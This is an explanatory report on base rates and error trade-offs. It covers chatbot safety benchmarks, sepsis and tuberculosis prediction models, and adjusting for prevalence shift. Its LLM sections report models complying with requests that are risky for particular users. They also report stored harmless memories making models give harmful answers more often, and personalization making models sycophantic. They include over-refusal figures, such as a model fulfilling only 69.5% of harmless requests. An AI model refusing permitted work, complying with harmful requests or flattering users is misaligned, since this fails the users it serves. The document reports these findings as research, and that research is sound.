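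Even in the app, 50,000 of every million users would be highly vulnerable and would get advice that scores 3.03 on average. These scores can't replace the severity figures in the formula for expected harm, because nobody knows how many more injuries to expect from advice that scores 3 than from advice that scores 5.

Part of the two-point drop may come from the grading instructions, which allowed the judge model to score highly vulnerable users one point lower than its own rules implied, and users of low vulnerability one point higher. If that allowance accounted for a full point in every highly vulnerable case, the clinic's average would be 4.32, and the plain test would still overstate safety by about three quarters of a point. The instructions contained no such allowance for users of medium vulnerability, yet their scores on health questions still fell by 0.54 to 0.97. Their scores fell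 only slightly on financial questions, and for Gemini the fall was not statistically significant, so the evidence on financial questions depends more on the grading allowance.

Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge model against human experts. They call the study exploratory and trust the direction of the effect more than its size. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade answers with the user's full profile in view, and its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those of human annotators on 350 cases. That makes it more plausible that a model can do this kind of grading, although their study used a different judge, scale and set of questions.

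The profiles are also invented, and the researchers chose them as clear examples of each level. They show what can happen to such people but not how many of them use a given chatbot, so an operator filling in the table for a real service would have to find those shares elsewhere.

### Models that have the profile and comply anyway

In Kempermann's first study, the models could not know whom they were advising. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a benchmark that gives models this information and tests them on requests that are harmless from most people but risky from someone with a particular illness or criminal record. One example is a question about how to start a fire quickly, which is ordinary from a camper but worrying from a convicted arsonist. Another is an order for beer from a pregnant woman.

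The researchers compiled 157 profiles from medical literature and lists of major crimes, and gathered 1,507 requests in three ways. Human annotators searched an existing set of hostile prompts for those that would be unsafe only from a certain kind of user, and named that user. The researchers kept the prompts on which GPT-4o agreed. GPT-4o also wrote new requests for each profile, which people checked. For the shopping requests, the researchers looked up products that people with a given condition should avoid and inserted them into a standard sentence. To catch models that refuse too much, they added 429 similar requests from users with no relevant condition or record.

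Eighteen models, most of them from 2024, received each request together with the user's profile. On average they refused 18.6% of the requests they should have refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at 63.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 31.9%, while GPT-4o mini refused 7.4%. Programs trained to detect harmful requests were among the worst, at 4% to 6%. By comparison, GPT-4 scored over 99% on an earlier benchmark of requests that are dangerous whoever makes them.

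The models did best on requests that might assist a crime, refusing 42.7% on average, and much worse on risks to mental health (16.7%) and physical health (10.3%). They also refused questions far more often than purchases, 43.1% against 9.9%. This matters for assistants that shop on a user's behalf, because the order may go through before anyone reads an answer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more often, but it also fulfilled only 69.5% of the harmless requests, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4o mini. When the researchers had Claude list what it should avoid with the particular user before responding, its refusals of unsafe requests rose to 83.5% and its help with harmless ones to 74.6%. Across fifteen models, the average refusal rate rose modestly, from 21.3% to 28.0%, and four models refused less often.

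U-SafeBench scores only whether a model refuses, with no category for a careful answer that helps and warns. A small model sorted each response into "refuse" or "fulfil" and matched human annotators on 92 of 100 samples. The benchmark also cut most responses off after 100 tokens, roughly 75 words. The paper reports that whether a model would refuse was usually clear by then, but any later warning would have been missed. Some of the expected refusals are also disputable. The benchmark expects a model to refuse when a person with depression asks for margarita ingredients, which many adults with depression would find insulting. Low scores therefore reflect both real danger and disagreement about how far a machine should overrule its user.

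### More personal context as a remedy

If a model gives harmful answers because it lacks facts about the user, supplying those facts should make its answers safer. Wu and colleagues tested this on 14,000 scenarios, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic. Giving six models the user's profile along with the question raised their average safety score from 2.79 to 4.00 out of 5.

Some facts raised the score much more than others. In a smaller sample, disclosing only the user's mental health raised it from 3.12 to 3.97, while disclosing only gender raised it to 3.33. Kempermann's fourteen facts had no separate entry for mood, which may be one reason disclosing five of them left such a large difference.

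A chatbot can also ask users for the facts it needs. Wu and colleagues built a system that chooses which facts to request and decides when it has enough. It asked an average of 2.7 questions per user and raised the average score from 2.86 to 3.77. Without such a system, models rarely ask. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5, a photograph and a question, but withheld a user profile that made the usual answer risky, such as a nut allergy when the question was about food. The models answered directly 86% to 99% of the time. Without the profile, none scored above 2.6 out of 5 in any subject, and all improved when they received it. Models that reasoned at length before answering asked no more often than the others.

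Every case in that benchmark had a high-risk profile, so the results describe what models do when context matters but don't measure how often it does. In the general app, a chatbot that asked everyone personal questions would ask a large majority who didn't need them, whereas at the clinic most of the questions would be worthwhile.

Many assistants now store facts about a user from earlier conversations to avoid repeating questions. This can weaken their safety behaviour, as Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*. Using their benchmark, PS-Bench, they gave five models stored histories of ordinary, harmless conversations through five different memory systems, then made requests that a model should refuse no matter who asks. In every combination, the models gave harmful answers more often than without the memories, with increases of 16% to 244%. They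 suggest that harmless background makes a harmful request look legitimate. The histories were partly synthetic and each test was a single request, so the rates in real use could differ.

Stored context also causes other problems. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* and found that profiles and memories made them agree too readily with the user, bring up personal facts where they did not belong and offer a narrower range of advice. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) treats memory as a safety-critical component for similar reasons, and tests whether reorganising the stored facts reduces the problem without deleting any.

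The findings for and against giving a model context about the user concern different kinds of request. Wu and colleagues studied people who ask ordinary questions and could be hurt by ordinary answers, while Guo and colleagues studied requests that are harmful from anyone. A clinic whose patients mostly want advice about their own health probably gains from giving the model their records. An operator whose users more often make harmful requests could lose more than it gains. But the same person can make both kinds of request. In PS-Bench the effect was largest for a simulated user who had lost close relatives and friends and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support. An adviser would also most need to know the state of mind of someone like that.

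Letting personal facts make a model more cautious, but never less, would keep most of the benefit. Guo and colleagues tested a similar approach. Before answering, their system looked for stored facts that might make a request seem acceptable and instructed the model not to use them as justification. In GPT-4o mini, the model they report in detail, this reduced harmful answers to about the level without memory, or below it, though with one memory system the assistant also became noticeably worse at using stored information. Never letting personal facts reduce caution would disadvantage people with good reasons for unusual questions, such as a nurse asking about dangerous doses, because the model could not take their profession into account.

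Stored facts also describe only the account holder. If a healthy parent asked about a baby's fever, a chatbot that relied on the parent's profile could give the adult dose without asking who the medicine is for.

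## How the base rate changes false alarms, missed cases and the best threshold

An operator that knows nothing about its individual users can still learn a lot from how many of them are in danger. In the phone app, about 36% of the alarms that the paracetamol check sends to a pharmacist are true. If the check keeps its 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity at the home-care agency, where 30% of questions are dangerous instead of 3%, 10,000 questions lead to 2,700 true alarms, 350 false ones and 300 missed cases. The pharmacist there would find 89% of the alarms justified and might well think the check had improved, although it misses ten times as many cases as in the app for the same number of questions.

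### From sensitivity to the share of true alarms

Sensitivity describes only cases and specificity only non-cases, so neither depends on how common cases are. Positive predictive value does, because alarms come from both. If p is the base rate, true alarms make up sensitivity × p of everyone checked, and false alarms make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). Hence:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

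With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, the share of flagged people who are true cases is 0.0108 / (0.0108 + 0.0982), or about 10%, at a base rate of 1.8%. At a base rate of 6.4%, it is 0.0384 / (0.0384 + 0.0936), or about 29%. Among 10,000 people, false alarms fall only from 982 to 936, because nearly everyone in both populations is a non-case. Missed cases rise from 72 to 256.

The same relationship is easier to use as odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a person is a case by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 6 here. For half of all alarms to be true at a base rate of 1.8%, the multiplier would have to be about 55. If sensitivity stays at 0.60, that requires a specificity of about 98.9%, so improving specificity is usually the only way to make alarms for a rare condition reliable.

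The chance that an unflagged person is a case also rises, from 0.8% in the first population to 2.9% in the second.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Improving how well a system separates cases from non-cases takes time, but an operator can move the decision threshold in a minute. Suppose the system gives each person a calibrated risk r, so that about 5% of the people it scores at 5% turn out to be cases. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed case, each compared with the right decision for that person. On average, an alarm costs (1 − r) × C_FP and silence costs r × C_FN, so the alarm is the better choice when:

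r > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold is a risk of 1/21, or 4.8%. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated risk already includes it. The same blood results imply a higher risk where a disease is common, so a patient may be above the threshold in one hospital and below it in another. A score tuned to one population loses its calibration when the base rate changes, though statisticians can sometimes correct it without retraining the system.

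Many systems produce a score that is not a risk at all. Their operators can choose a point on the *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) for every possible threshold. A strict threshold sits at the bottom left, with few alarms of either kind, and loosening it moves the system up and to the right. The average cost per person is:

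p × (1 − sensitivity) × C_FN + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × C_FP

This cost is lowest where the slope of the curve equals:

((1 − p) / p) × (C_FP / C_FN)

ROC curves normally start steep and flatten out, so a rarer condition, which requires a larger slope, has a stricter best threshold. The table compares two invented settings of the same system for 10,000 people, with each false alarm counted as 1 unit of harm and each missed case as 20.

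| | Base rate 1.8% | Base rate 6.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (sensitivity 60%, specificity 90%) | 72 missed, 982 false alarms, harm 2,422 | 256 missed, 936 false alarms, harm 6,056 |
| Loose (sensitivity 80%, specificity 75%) | 36 missed, 2,455 false alarms, harm 3,175 | 128 missed, 2,340 false alarms, harm 4,900 |

The strict setting is better in the first population and the loose one in the second, which is consistent with the slope formula. Loosening the threshold raises sensitivity by 20 points and the false alarm rate by 15, a slope of 1.33. That is below the 2.73 needed to justify loosening at the lower base rate but above the 0.73 needed at the higher one.

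The harm done by each type of error also varies between populations, and this can change which setting is better. If the people in the first population are frail, so that a missed case does 60 times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm is 5,302 at the strict setting and 4,615 at the loose one, so the loose setting is better even though the condition is rare. The harm from a false alarm varies too, since one that takes five minutes on a quiet ward can delay a dying patient's treatment on a full one.

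### The Epic sepsis model at four health systems

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, sells a model that scores each adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic says 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested that version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, after each had fine-tuned it on its own past patients.

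The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) contributed tertiary centres, which take the most complicated referrals. Emory Healthcare contributed six academic and community hospitals in Atlanta, and MetroHealth contributed a Cleveland safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little money or insurance. For each site, the researchers found the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases and counted the false alarms at that threshold.

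| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis incidence | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Incidence after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alarms that were true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

*AUROC* is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen septic patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The model put such a pair in the wrong order 8 times in 100 at MetroHealth and 18 times in 100 at Michigan. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it does not show how well the model performs at any particular one. It also does not depend on the base rate, so if only the base rate had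 differed between the hospitals, the four values would have been the same.

With sensitivity fixed at 60%, the number of missed cases rises in proportion to incidence. Among 10,000 encounters at MetroHealth, the model missed 72 of 180 sepsis cases and raised roughly 400 false alarms. Among the same number at OHSU, it missed 256 of 640 cases and raised roughly 1,100 false alarms. Alarms were slightly more reliable at OHSU, but the model missed about three and a half times as many septic patients there.

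MetroHealth had far less sepsis than OHSU, but its 96% specificity kept its share of true alarms close to OHSU's. With OHSU's 88% specificity, only about 8% of MetroHealth's alarms would have been true. Michigan had the lowest share of true alarms, although its sepsis incidence was more than twice MetroHealth's. Even when the base rate is high, many alarms can be false if patients without the condition look similar to those who have it.

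The reported sensitivity leaves out another group of missed patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a complete blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that time. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as unflagged would cut the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Their doctors may already have been treating many of them, since the study's definition of sepsis required orders for antibiotics and a culture. For the same reason, the study could not count untreated sepsis.

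### Why the model did worse where sepsis was more common

Wong and colleagues think the model recognises sepsis better when it begins in the community than when it begins in hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, 60% to 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% to 44% at the tertiary centres. A racing heart and abnormal blood results stand out in a patient who arrives from home, but a patient recovering from a transplant may have both for other reasons. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a 2026 study of one institution, supports this explanation. It found a statistically significant link to sepsis for 95.1% of clinical variables in the emergency department but only 37.7% in intensive care, although having fewer patients in a service can also make a link harder to establish.

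The tertiary centres also look worse partly because their patients stay longer and researchers count a single high score as an alarm. A patient who stays for days without sepsis therefore has more chances to trigger a false alarm. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth.

A higher base rate alone does not explain the weaker results. OHSU had more sepsis than Michigan but also a higher AUROC. Four sites are too few to separate the effects of prevalence, illness and length of stay.

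An earlier study, *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023), found a similar pattern in version 1, which Epic released in 2018. It covered nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters between 2020 and mid-2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common, and the researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. Wong and colleagues found that version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and threshold, but its performance still differs between types of hospital.

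The model may not be most useful where it is most accurate. Per 10,000 encounters, the alarms at OHSU caught 276 more cases than those at MetroHealth and produced about 730 more false alarms. If catching one case is worth more than about three false alarms, the model does more good at OHSU, even though it is less accurate there. This assumes that alarms lead to earlier treatment. Wong and colleagues found that the median true alarm came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, but the study did not test whether the alarms saved lives.

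### One threshold for every age

Wong and colleagues also audited the model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients had higher rates of sepsis. The model's performance closely followed each group's sepsis rate, and the researchers saw no major departure from that trend that suggested an effect of these characteristics themselves. The audit compared incidence, scores and AUROC, but did not measure how many cases a hospital would miss in each group at its chosen threshold.

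*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reported those errors for 31,951 hospitalisations in a three-hospital network around Boston. The study used the general version of the model, without local fine-tuning, and a threshold of 25 for everyone.

| Age | Sepsis incidence | Sensitivity | Specificity | True share of alarms | Missed per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 |
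|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% | 46 | about 80 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% | 111 | about 870 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% | 232 | about 3,000 |

The single threshold missed almost two thirds of septic patients under 34 and set off false alarms for nearly a third of patients over 69 without sepsis. The share of alarms that were correct was highest in the youngest group, even though sepsis was ten times rarer there, because so few young patients without sepsis reached the threshold score of 25.

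This pattern doesn't prove the model is faulty. Few young patients reach a high risk of sepsis, so a single threshold for everyone will catch a smaller share of their cases, and in general no calibrated score can give groups with different base rates the same error rates. But there is a case for a lower threshold for young patients. There were only 80 false alarms per 10,000 hospitalisations, so staff could handle more, and a 25-year-old who dies loses more years of life than an 80-year-old. The evidence is thin, though, because only 54 patients under 34 had sepsis.

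### Tuberculosis X-rays: the same risk at different scores

Programmes that screen for tuberculosis have to choose a threshold directly. Software scores a chest X-ray for abnormality, and people who score above the threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test, usually the molecular test Xpert. The World Health Organization has recommended such software since 2021 for people aged 15 and over. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* puts the prevalence of tuberculosis at under 5% among people screened by a programme and 10% to 20% among patients who come to a clinic and need triage.

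WHO's target for the sorting test is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. At those values, about 6% of alarms would be true at a prevalence of 2% and 35% at a prevalence of 15%, while missed cases per 10,000 people would rise from 20 to 150. WHO adds that X-rays from community screening more often show early disease, and that missing a case has different ethical consequences for someone who came for help than for someone who did not. C_FN in the cost formula therefore differs between these two groups.

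Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, applied a rule of the same form in Uganda. They screened 52,835 people with the program qXR, which gives scores from 0 to 1, and looked for the score at which a person's chance of a positive sputum test reached 2%. At that risk, a programme does 50 tests on average to find one case, so using it as the cutoff treats finding a case as worth 50 tests.

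| Group | Score at 1% risk | Score at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.44 | 0.89 |

The cut-off score is higher for older women because the same score is weaker evidence of disease in them. Tuberculosis is rarer in women, at 0.3% of those screened compared with 1.2% of men, and older people more often have abnormal lungs for other reasons. The cut-off of 0.89 is uncertain, because only 14 women with scores between 0.5 and 0.89 tested positive.

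The four separate thresholds caught 76.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold with the same false alarm rate. That gain was small and barely statistically significant, and it could not be distinguished from noise when the researchers used a 1% risk instead. Local thresholds also depend on how many people with scores below 0.1 have tuberculosis, which Sung and colleagues had to assume because nobody tested them. Raising that assumption from 0.1% to 0.3% lowered the share of cases caught by the separate thresholds to 63.8%.

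### Past tuberculosis and HIV pull in opposite directions

*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve commercial programs on X-rays from 774 people in South Africa, a third of whom had tuberculosis. At a threshold of 0.5, one of them, qXR, had a specificity of 87.3% in people who had never had tuberculosis before and 37.3% in those who had. To catch 90% of cases, it needed a threshold of 0.14 in the first group and 0.34 in the second. At 0.34, it still wrongly flagged two thirds of the people in the second group who did not currently have tuberculosis.

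Old lung scars look like active tuberculosis on an X-ray. At a threshold of 0.5, an alarm multiplied the odds of tuberculosis by about 6 in people who had never had the disease, but by only 1.4 in people who had. Changing the threshold can't fix so weak a signal. Sung and colleagues found that people with past tuberculosis are also more likely to have it again, so raising their threshold to spare them tests would miss cases in a high-risk group. In their review *Beyond overall accuracy*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) suggest a separate route for these patients, in which clinicians compare the new X-ray with older ones.

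HIV, by contrast, can increase missed cases, because advanced infection can make tuberculosis less visible on an X-ray and HIV makes the disease more likely. In a pooled analysis reported by Chen and colleagues, the sensitivity of two programs was 13.4 percentage points lower in people with HIV, while a third showed no clear difference. In a Zambian study they describe, sensitivity was 90% in people without HIV and 82% in people with it. If, for illustration, 5% of the first group and 15% of the second had tuberculosis, the program would miss 50 cases per 10,000 people without HIV and 270 per 10,000 with it. Qin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference by HIV status, but their study included only 65 people with both infections. Chen and colleagues conclude that a low score should never delay a laboratory test for a person with HIV who needs one, so the threshold would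 not decide whether that person is tested.

### Setting the threshold on site

A threshold that works in one country can miss many more cases in another. In an earlier evaluation, a program called CAD4TB caught 90% of cases at a threshold of 50 out of 100. In the South African group, Qin and colleagues found that the same threshold would catch only 64%, and that reaching 90% required lowering it to 3. Results also varied between programs. At a threshold of 0.5, some caught under half of cases and another caught 89%. Software updates can also change how a threshold performs. Chen and colleagues found that after one manufacturer updated its program, specificity at the old threshold fell from 45.8% to 23.1%.

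WHO therefore calls it "essential" to set the threshold for TB detection software for each programme, setting and population, and advises programmes to keep monitoring the results. In June 2025 it announced that six products met its standards (EATG, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025), but it has set no universal threshold. The most rigorous method is a local study following the 2021 toolkit *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. In slides for tuberculosis programmes, the Stop TB Partnership lists three less demanding options, including "set and forget".

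*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening project in Manila where staff screened up to 87 people a day but the laboratory could take only about 30 referrals from the software. The staff first set the CAD4TB threshold at 25, close to the score that matched their radiologists' referral rate. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5% of people, more than the laboratory could handle, so they raised the threshold to 28. About eight months later they raised it to 32, which reduced referrals from 32.6% to 24.7%.

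At the higher threshold, the share of tests that were positive rose from 15.2% to 17.4%, but the cases found fell from 4.9% to 4.2% of everyone screened. If the people who came were similar in both periods, the change avoided about 800 tests per 10,000 people screened and missed about 68 more cases, or one more missed case for every twelve tests avoided. The Ugandan rule would have allowed up to 50 tests to find one case. The two programmes gave very different weights to a missed case, although the Manila staff never wrote theirs down.

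### When false alarms turn into missed cases

If the threshold stays fixed while the base rate rises, missed cases become the dangerous error, because there are more of them and the system looks better as a larger share of its alarms are true. When the base rate falls, there are fewer cases to miss, and false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms. A single false alarm usually does little harm, but staff learn to ignore a system that keeps producing them.

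The workload from alarms depends on how often the system alerts, since the base rate over the next few hours is much lower than over a whole stay. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to evaluate between four and eight alarms to find one case of sepsis at any point in the hospitalisation, but between 24 and 69 to find one that would begin within four hours. Tuttle and colleagues found 6 false alarms for every true one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they assessed the model's predictions hour by hour. They judged that a hospital probably could not sustain 24, but nobody saw the alerts during the study, so it could not measure alert fatigue.

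Alarm fatigue can increase the number of missed cases. In the population with a base rate of 1.8%, the alarms catch 108 of 180 cases. If nurses act on only half of the alarms, they reach 54 patients, and the number missed rises from 72 to 126. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers sensitivity to 50% but raises specificity to 97%, so that 23% of alarms are true. If nurses then act on nine alarms in ten, they reach 81 patients and miss 99. The stricter threshold detects fewer cases, but nurses reach more patients, provided that they respond more often when alarms are more accurate.

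Many hospitals instead silence repeat alarms for some hours. Wong and colleagues estimated that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alarms but that the share of true ones would stay low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing, the model's AUROC in the hourly analysis fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They attributed the drop to early false alarms silencing later correct ones. The hourly figures from Boston may understate performance at other hospitals, because the four systems in the larger study had fine-tuned their models and scored 0.75 to 0.85 on a similar measure.

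The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would raise about 37 false alarms for every true one, or about 40 million false alarms a week among 800 million users. That may be acceptable if an alarm only adds a helpline number to the reply, but if it alerts the police or a parent, false alarms could do serious harm. On a support service where 15% of users were at such risk, about three in four alarms would be true, but the same detector would miss 150 at-risk people in every 10,000 users, compared with one or two in every 10,000 ChatGPT users.

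## What happens when the population served differs from the population tested

A detector that catches 90% of people planning suicide among ChatGPT's users may not catch 90% of those on a support service. The service's users may be older or younger, they may use different words for their distress, and its staff may define "at risk" differently. Simple arithmetic can correct for some of these differences, but others require new tests or a new model, and an operator who mistakes one kind for another can make the system worse.

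### Who the people are, how many are ill and what illness looks like

*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, a 2025 study, describes two kinds of distribution shift, one in patient demographics and one in the prevalence of cancer. Patients at Emory University were younger than the Duke University patients in the original data, and a higher share of them were Black. In the Duke test set, 36 of 78 masses were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. Performance dropped outside Duke. In the third dataset, a program that called every mass malignant would have been right more than 99% of the time.

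In a third kind of shift, the cases look different from those in the test. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert only after making the diagnosis. A model that relied on the tube would miss untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis.

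The meaning of the label can also change. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital encounters and found incidences of 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2%. An operator who saw only these rates might lower every patient's score, believing that sepsis had become rarer, even though the patients were the same. *Causality matters in medical imaging* warns that a change in labels has no clear solution unless researchers know what caused it, and that they may have to relabel part of the data.

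In practice, a change in population often combines several shifts. A hospital with older patients will usually have more sepsis, and its septic patients may also present differently from those in a younger population.

### Reweighting test results to a new mix of people

When only the group shares change, an operator can predict the new overall failure rate without a new test by weighting each group's failure rate by its new share. The table shows this calculation for two invented hospitals, using the error rates by age from the Boston sepsis study.

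| | University town | Retirement town |
|---|---|---|
| Patients under 34 | 50% | 5% |
| Patients aged 34 to 69 | 35% | 15% |
| Patients over 69 | 15% | 80% |
| Missed sepsis cases per 10,000 | 97 | 205 |
| False alarms per 10,000 | about 790 | about 2,530 |

A tester who has the individual results can reach the same answer by weighting each test case by its group's new share divided by its old share. Very large weights are a sign that the test has too little data on a group. If infants make up 20 of 1,000 test cases but 60% of the new population, each infant gets a weight of 30, and the result is only about as precise as a fresh test on 55 people. If the test included no infants, reweighting can't account for them.

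The method assumes that the failure rate within each group stays the same. That is doubtful when the groups are broad, since "over 69" covers both a fit 70-year-old having a knee operation and a 95-year-old from a nursing home.

### Correcting a score for a new prevalence

A calibrated score combines the old prevalence with the evidence about this particular person. In odds, the two parts multiply, so an operator can take out the old prevalence and put in the new one:

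New odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose a model was built in a population where 10% of people had a condition, and the operator now uses it where only 2% have it. If the model gives someone a risk of 0.30, that person's odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, before adjusting for the new population. The overall odds of having the condition were 0.10/0.90, or 0.111, in the old population and are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204, in the new one. The person's adjusted odds are therefore 0.43 × 0.0204/0.111, or about 0.079, which is a risk of about 0.07.

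Skipping this step leads to unwarranted alarms even if the threshold is right. The best threshold in the earlier cost example is a true risk of 4.8%, which corresponds to an old score of 0.21 in the new population. An operator that kept the old scores would raise an alarm for everyone who scored between 0.048 and 0.21, even though their true risk is below the threshold.

The correction changes everyone's score but keeps people in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. It calibrates the predicted risks but doesn't make the model any better at telling cases from non-cases.

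Adjusting a model's scores for how common a condition is in the new population is valid only if the condition causes the signs the model uses. A tumour causes the shadow on a scan, so the shadow looks the same however common tumours are. But if a model predicts lung cancer from how much people smoke, it uses a cause of the disease. Cancer will be more common in a new town with more smokers, but someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day has the same risk in either town. The old score was therefore already right, and raising it would count the extra smokers twice.

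Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, tested the correction on models that predict whether an infection will resist an antibiotic before the laboratory result arrives. Using 7.5 million results from four US academic medical centres, they trained models on three centres, applied them to the fourth, and measured the average gap between the predicted risks and the observed frequencies. The correction narrowed this gap in fifteen of twenty comparisons. In five of the twenty, the resistance rate at the new centre differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points. The correction narrowed the gap in four of those five, and the average fell from 6.1 points to 3.7. When they resampled the data to simulate a hospital where 40% of results showed resistance, the correction reduced the median gap from 20 points to 6.

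These results slightly overstate how well the correction works, because the researchers used the actual rate of resistance at the new centre, which a hospital would have to estimate. A single rate for the whole hospital may also be inadequate. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues cite a study in which the share of *E. coli* infections not susceptible to a common antibiotic ranged from about 5% to about 36% across units.

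### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

An operator often has the system's predictions for a new place long before it learns who was actually ill. Two standard methods let the operator estimate the prevalence from those predictions alone.

The first uses the *confusion matrix*, the table of true and false alarms and missed cases from the original test. The share of people the system flags is the denominator of the formula for positive predictive value, in which the operator now knows everything except the prevalence, p. Solving for p gives:

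p = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At the home-care agency, the paracetamol check flagged 30.5% of questions. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, p is 0.255/0.85, or 30%, which is correct. But if the check had learned mostly from questions about babies and caught only 60% of the agency's cases, it would flag 21.5% of questions. The same formula, still assuming 90% sensitivity, would give 19%, so the operator would underestimate the danger.

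The second way is *expectation-maximisation*, which Saerens and colleagues applied to this problem in 2002. The operator starts with the old prevalence as a guess, corrects every score using that guess, and uses the average corrected score as the next guess. This repeats until the guess stops changing. Suppose that at the old site, where prevalence was 10%, a model gave one person in ten a score of 0.55 and everyone else 0.05. At a new site where the true prevalence is 2%, it gives only 6% of people the high score. The average score there is 8%, which becomes the first new guess. The next two guesses are 6.7% and 5.7%, and the guesses eventually settle at 2%.

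Expectation-maximisation needs scores that were already well calibrated. Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, proposes adjusting the estimate after each prediction instead, and found this more accurate on two standard sets of small images. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a simpler option for operators that can obtain some labels, which is to shift all scores by one constant, in log-odds, until their average matches the prevalence in a small labelled sample. In its example, the outcome is whether a patient has an event within two years, so those labels would take two years to obtain.

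### Two tests of what happens without a correction

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured how ignoring prevalence shifts affects medical image analysis. They trained neural networks on 30 tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy. They tested each network on a set with equal numbers of each class, then on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest.

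Calibration got worse as the imbalance grew, and decision thresholds tuned on the balanced set were no longer optimal. The F1 score, a popular measure that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are true, differed from its value on the balanced set by as much as 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling the network's confidence, a common form of recalibration, did not solve the problem. A version that also used the expected prevalences kept the calibration error close to zero and lowered the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 25%, with all errors weighted equally. It still worked when those prevalences were slightly wrong. For reporting results, the researchers recommend the cost formula for a threshold, calculated with the new population's prevalence instead of the test set's.

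Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 papers using the same image collections mentioned recalibration. The group has since published a new workflow, and other researchers have developed a way to detect prevalence shifts automatically, according to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026).

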